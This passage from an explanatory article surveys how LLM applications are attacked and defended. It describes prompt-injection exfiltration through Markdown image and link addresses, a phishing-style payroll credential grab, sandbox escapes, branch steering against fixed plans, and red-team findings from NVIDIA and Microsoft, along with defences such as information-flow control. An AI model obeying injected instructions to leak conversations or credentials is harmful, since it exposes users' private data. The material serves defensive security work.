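More broadly, Harang advised developers to harden plugins as if they were exposed to the internet. Developers may check requests to an internal service less strictly because only the company's own software can reach it, but an LLM that reads email from outside the company lets strangers reach it indirectly. He also told developers to keep passwords and access keys away from the LLM, because an attacker may be able to extract anything in its prompt.

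### Sandboxes for generated code

Parameterization doesn't suit an application whose purpose is to run code that an LLM generates. In its 2025 follow-up to the talk, NVIDIA advised developers to avoid this design where they can and instead use the LLM's response to select from a fixed set of permitted functions. A charting assistant, for example, could offer a dozen kinds of chart. If users need more freedom, the code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access.

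For the data-analysis application, Harang's short-term fix was to block the release, and his long-term fix was a hardened sandbox that exists only briefly. He imagined telling the attacker: "Enjoy your shell. With no external network. For the next 30 seconds." A shell lets someone run commands on a computer. Without a network connection, the attacker can't use it to send data out directly or attack other machines, and anything they installed disappears after 30 seconds.

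NVIDIA rates the risk as high when the code runs alongside the application, medium when it runs in a Docker container (a lightly separated environment on the same machine), and low when it runs on a separate machine. Giving each user a separate sandbox also keeps one user's code away from another's session. These measures take more computing and maintenance, but that seems justified for code that an attacker may have written.

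A sandbox does not protect the data inside it. Malicious code can read everything the application has loaded and include it in the answer, so the application should load only data the user is allowed to see. Lynch and Harang therefore recommend isolating generated code from sensitive data and from tools that use the network.

### Links and images that carry data out

Even without plugins, an application can send data to an attacker through the user's browser. Many chat applications display the LLM's output as Markdown, a notation for formatting text, links and images. A web address can include extra text after a question mark, and the server at that address receives the text with the request.

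The attacker injects instructions, for example through a planted document, that tell the LLM to encode part of the conversation and add it to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the application displays the answer, the browser requests the image, and that part of the conversation appears in the server's log. The user doesn't have to click anything and may notice only a broken picture. A link works the same way but sends nothing until the user clicks it.

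Harang credited the security researcher Johann Rehberger with the first public version of this attack he knew of, which appeared in 2023 and used an image. NVIDIA's version had to get past a filter that removed links, and then showed the user an inviting link with the stolen data in its address. Lynch and Harang later gave an example that also collects new information. A malicious email makes an assistant ask anyone with a payroll question for their username and password, then put both into a link that appears to lead to the company's payroll site.

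NVIDIA recommends one or more of these fixes:

- A content security policy, which is a rule that the browser enforces, can allow images only from listed sites. It stops the automatic version of the attack, provided that attackers can't read the requests those sites receive.
- The application can show the full address of a link before opening it, or make users copy and paste it. This helps only if users look at the address and recognize that something is wrong.
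- The application can try to remove links, HTML and Markdown from the LLM's output. Harang's own case shows that an attacker may get past such a filter.
- As a last resort, the application can disable active content altogether, which also removes useful links and images.

An application can remove links written by the LLM and still follow Harang's advice to link each RAG answer to its source documents. The application has a record of which documents it retrieved, so its own code can then add their addresses. Lynch and Harang's recommendation to use links only from static sources suggests this approach.

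Rehberger published the attack in mid-2023, but NVIDIA was still finding the flaw in October 2025 and listed it among its three most significant findings. Developers may overlook it because displaying an answer doesn't look like giving the LLM a tool, yet the displayed output can trigger a request to any server on the internet.

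## Whether traditional security principles are enough

Near the end of his talk, Harang summarized his thesis: "The problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new." An attack surface is everything an outsider can use to get something into a system or out of it. Security engineers knew about code execution, SQL injection and careless file permissions long before LLMs. In Harang's view, attackers could now exploit these problems through text that a model reads.

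### Three old rules and three new considerations

Harang gave his final advice under the heading "The Old Ways still apply; eat your veggies":

1. Identify and analyse the trust boundaries.
2. Trace data flows, particularly where data can enter or leave the application.
3. Apply least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its task requires, and output minimization, which means keeping error messages and intermediate results to a minimum.

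He then added three things that developers newly had to consider:

1. LLMs are inherently "(slightly) unreliable", so developers should design around their failures.
2. An attacker can control an LLM's output, so developers should keep track of where "tainted" data goes.
3. External data is an input to the application, so developers should ask who else can supply it.

Harang's cases fit traditional security principles well. A developer who had mapped the boundary between the LLM and the Python interpreter would have seen the flaw in LangChain's mathematics plugin. Tracing the interview notes would have led to the logs. In the data-analysis application, output minimization would have hidden the guardrail's results from the attacker. However, identifying the principle that a known flaw violated is easier than finding an unknown flaw by following the principle. Harang did not compare teams that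 followed these principles with teams that didn't.

The second and third new considerations are close to the old rule about data flows. Web developers already treated anything a visitor typed as potentially hostile, and they now have to do the same with the output of a component their own company runs.

The unreliability of LLMs is a bigger change. Ordinary code usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so one test of a case is strong evidence of how the code will handle it. An LLM that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

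### Why a prompt has no parameterized query

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directly challenged the idea that the problems are the same, though it didn't mention Harang. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warned that many security professionals with a web application background misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection.

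Developers can stop SQL injection with a parameterized query. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for a value, such as a customer's name, and the application sends the name to the database separately. The database treats the name as a value and never as an instruction, so if an attacker types in SQL commands, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

A prompt does not separate instructions from data, because the model receives both as one stream of tokens. David C's example is a recruiter who asks an LLM whether a CV meets the job's requirements. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, but these methods only make the attack less likely to work.

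David C therefore prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the risk and impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

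Harang accepted most of this. His talk started from the same problem, and NVIDIA had written in 2023 that this lack of separation made prompt injection impossible to mitigate effectively. The parameterization he recommended applies to the plugin's interface, not to the prompt. It also guarantees less than a parameterized query does. In the weather plugin, an attacker who controls the prompt can't choose the web address but can still choose the city.

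Harang and David C still differ on what developers should take from the comparison. "The problems are the same" is good advice for someone securing a database behind an LLM, because the database needs the same protection as before, but it could mislead someone who expects a complete fix for the LLM itself. David C also suggests that some applications shouldn't use an LLM at all. Harang recommended blocking one release, but none of his six rules covers when a developer should decide against using an LLM.

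### Assuming that the injection succeeds

Security engineers often "assume breach", meaning they design a system as if an intruder were already inside. In their August 2025 Black Hat talk, Lynch and Harang crossed out "breach" and wrote "prompt injection". They added two other principles: "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" and "Once tainted, always untrusted".

They also described a "universal antipattern", a bad design that they told developers to watch for everywhere. In this design, a system passes untrusted input to a component that an attacker can manipulate, then sends the component's output to a tool. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to help resolve open issues in a public software project. Anyone can file an issue, the agent reads it, and the agent can run commands on the programmer's computer.

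Taint is easier to follow through a fixed sequence of steps than through a level 3 agent, which chooses its own. Lynch and Harang therefore advised developers to minimize autonomy wherever possible and to require more manual approval as untrusted data approaches sensitive tools.

They kept the 2024 thesis that most "AI" vulnerabilities need "normal" ones to cause harm, presenting it on a slide headed "Appsec still exists" (application security). That fits the code-execution cases, but a false answer from a poisoned document can cause harm without any other flaw. For misinformation, they recommended accepting the risk, citing sources and educating users.

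### Testing a defence by design

Developers can also write the rule about tainted data into the software. Prudentia, an agent developed at Microsoft, does this with information-flow control, a technique that dates back to at least the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

Every piece of data is labeled as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data. When a summary combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision. Otherwise, the user must approve the action.

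With these rules alone, an agent that read a single email from a stranger would need approval for every later consequential action. Prudentia therefore keeps untrusted text in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A separate model without tools can process the text. If the planning model has to read it, the agent can ask the user to endorse it first. For an emailed list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

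The researchers tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from its task, even if the attacker didn't reach their goal. The ranges cover four OpenAI models.

| Website | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Prudentia | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Prudentia |
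|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (48 tests) | 15–29% | 0% | 63–73% | 73–85% |
| Reddit (36 tests) | 36–61% | 0% | 25–47% | 50–64% |

Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent with every model, because the injected instructions often confused the undefended agent. No attack succeeded against Prudentia because its planning model never received the attacker's text, so cleverer wording would not have helped. However, this protection depends on correct labels. The researchers marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the rest of each page as trusted. The protection would fail if an attacker could write in a part marked as trusted, so Harang's first rule about mapping trust boundaries still matters.

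WASP is also an easy test of usefulness. Its users only want to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading anything untrusted. AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks in banking, travel and office work, is harder. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50% for an earlier information-flow design and 24% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The AgentDojo results are weak evidence about security, because the researchers assumed that users would reject any malicious action they had to approve.

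### What fixed plans cost

CaMeL, an earlier design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is stricter because a planning model writes the complete plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. David C calls the work one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic designs like these reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the comparison unfair because the defended agents had to work without human approval, while the undefended ones acted as if a person had approved everything.

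*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plan has to cover every screen that might appear, so its average length grew from 52 lines of code on AgentDojo to 213. On 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 57% if it had five attempts at each task and someone could pick out the one that worked. It completed 28% on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

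An injected instruction cannot add an action to such a plan, but an attacker can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, if a plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click on it. The weather plugin had the same problem, but an attacker can do more harm by choosing clicks than by choosing a city. The researchers tried two additional checks, and their attacks got past both. Some of the researchers work for AI Sequrity, a company that may have a commercial interest in this kind of defence, but they reported its weaknesses in detail.

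In March 2026, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argued that fixed plans and fixed rules aren't enough for general-purpose agents. Its co-authors are mostly from NVIDIA and include the Red Team's Kai Greshake. One example is a CaMeL rule that allows a payment only if the user named the recipient. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the legitimate payment because the recipient's details are in the email. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, the rule allows the payment even if a malicious web page has inflated the amount.

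This makes one of Harang's old rules, least privilege, hard to apply, because someone must know in advance what a task needs. For example, a user might ask an agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace chat service, and say the details are in a message from Bob. Nobody can list the right username and channels until the agent has read the message, so the permissions depend on text that an attacker might have written.

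Xiang and colleagues recommend fixed rules wherever they work. For the remaining decisions, they would let a model judge proposed changes to the plan, but show it only a structured description of each change, not the attacker's raw text. People would decide ambiguous cases. They did not test the complete design.

They also warned that current benchmarks create a false sense of both usefulness and security. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or permissions mid-task, and the benchmarks' attacks don't adapt to the defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) addresses the first problem with tasks that force agents to change their strategy as they learn more. The lack of adaptive attacks matters more for defences that try to recognize malicious text than for Prudentia's zeros, which don't depend on how an attack is worded.

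### Six months of agent tests

The Red Team returned to case reports in July 2026. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of the team's tests on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Most were connected to a chat service. The team usually found the same four failures in the agents it managed to exploit.

| Failure | Recommended control |
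|---|---|
| People could use an agent without specific permission | Admit only authorized users, and give the agent no more permissions than the person asking has |
| The agent's tools could run arbitrary code | Avoid command-line tools where possible, and otherwise allow only necessary commands in a hardened sandbox |
| The agent's network connections were unrestricted | Block all connections except those the task needs |
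| The agent could reach secrets in plain text | Keep secrets in a separate manager and issue short-lived credentials for narrow purposes |

NVIDIA called the lack of access control the most common failure. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone authorized to use the internal network, so a colleague could act with that employee's permissions. Security engineers would have recognized this mistake before LLMs existed, which supports Harang's thesis. As in 2024, though, NVIDIA didn't publish how many agents it tested or how many had each flaw.

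Instructions in the prompt and second models that checked the agent's behaviour routinely failed to stop the testers. Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were significantly harder to test, and network restrictions slowed the testers and made their attacks less reliable. But the testers could often get credentials out through the chat itself, so restricting the network does not make it safe to leave secrets where an agent can read them.

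This finding led NVIDIA to reject a piece of conventional security advice. Developers often give a program its passwords and access keys as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of files on disk and is reasonable as long as only the developer's own code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands can display the variables. NVIDIA now recommends that only the process that needs a secret fetch it, at the moment it is needed.

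The change was already under way in January, when NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommended short-lived credentials over long-lived ones in environment variables. In 2024, Harang had told developers to keep keys away from the LLM. The principle of isolating secrets still held, but a standard way of applying it no longer worked because the agent was now inside the trust boundary. Developers who follow the "Old Ways" as a checklist, without examining the assumptions behind each item, could miss changes like this.

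NVIDIA found that frontier models, the most capable ones available, were harder to manipulate, but it gave no figures for how much harder. Attackers with enough time and expertise could still subvert nearly all of these models. NVIDIA listed eight controls in rough order of importance and put using recent models last.

NVIDIA has an interest in some of this advice, since its July list of suitable sandboxes includes its own product, OpenShell, alongside Docker and virtual machines. The general case for isolation doesn't depend on OpenShell, because the other two are established alternatives. But the list makes the three look more alike than they are. In January, NVIDIA warned that containers such as Docker's share the host operating system's kernel, and recommended full virtualization instead.

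### Evidence from Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison from Microsoft, whose AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team's remit was broader than the scope of Harang's talk and included harmful content and bias.

One of its cases supports Harang's thesis more directly than his own examples do. An application that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems. LangChain's APIChain had the same type of flaw, but here the LLM played no part in it. Microsoft's product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

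In another operation, the team used prompt injection to find an application's internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private data. The model was essential to this attack. Microsoft's seventh lesson, that LLMs "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones", covers both cases. This wording gives more weight to the new risks than Harang's "(somewhat)" does. The two teams agree on design. Bullwinkel and colleagues tell developers to assume that an LLM given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, which is close to Harang's rule that an attacker can control the output.

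Microsoft's evidence has much the same limits as NVIDIA's. Microsoft reports how many products it tested, but not how many had each flaw. Still, two red teams working on different companies' products reached similar conclusions, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from the habits of NVIDIA's developers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft expect layers of defence to largely contain prompt injection, as they did the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers widely exploited in the early 2000s. David C of the NCSC uses the same example to argue the opposite, because computers can enforce a separation between data and instructions in memory and current LLMs have nothing equivalent. The experiments suggest that both could be partly right. Software around the model can contain many attacks, as Prudentia did on simple tasks, but the model itself remains as vulnerable to injected instructions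 as before.

Harang and David C also give conflicting advice about logs. Harang preferred to store no prompts or responses, while David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the LLM receives and produces. Attackers are likely to need several attempts, and their failed tool calls can reveal them. A company could therefore record only the tool calls, although these may also contain private data.
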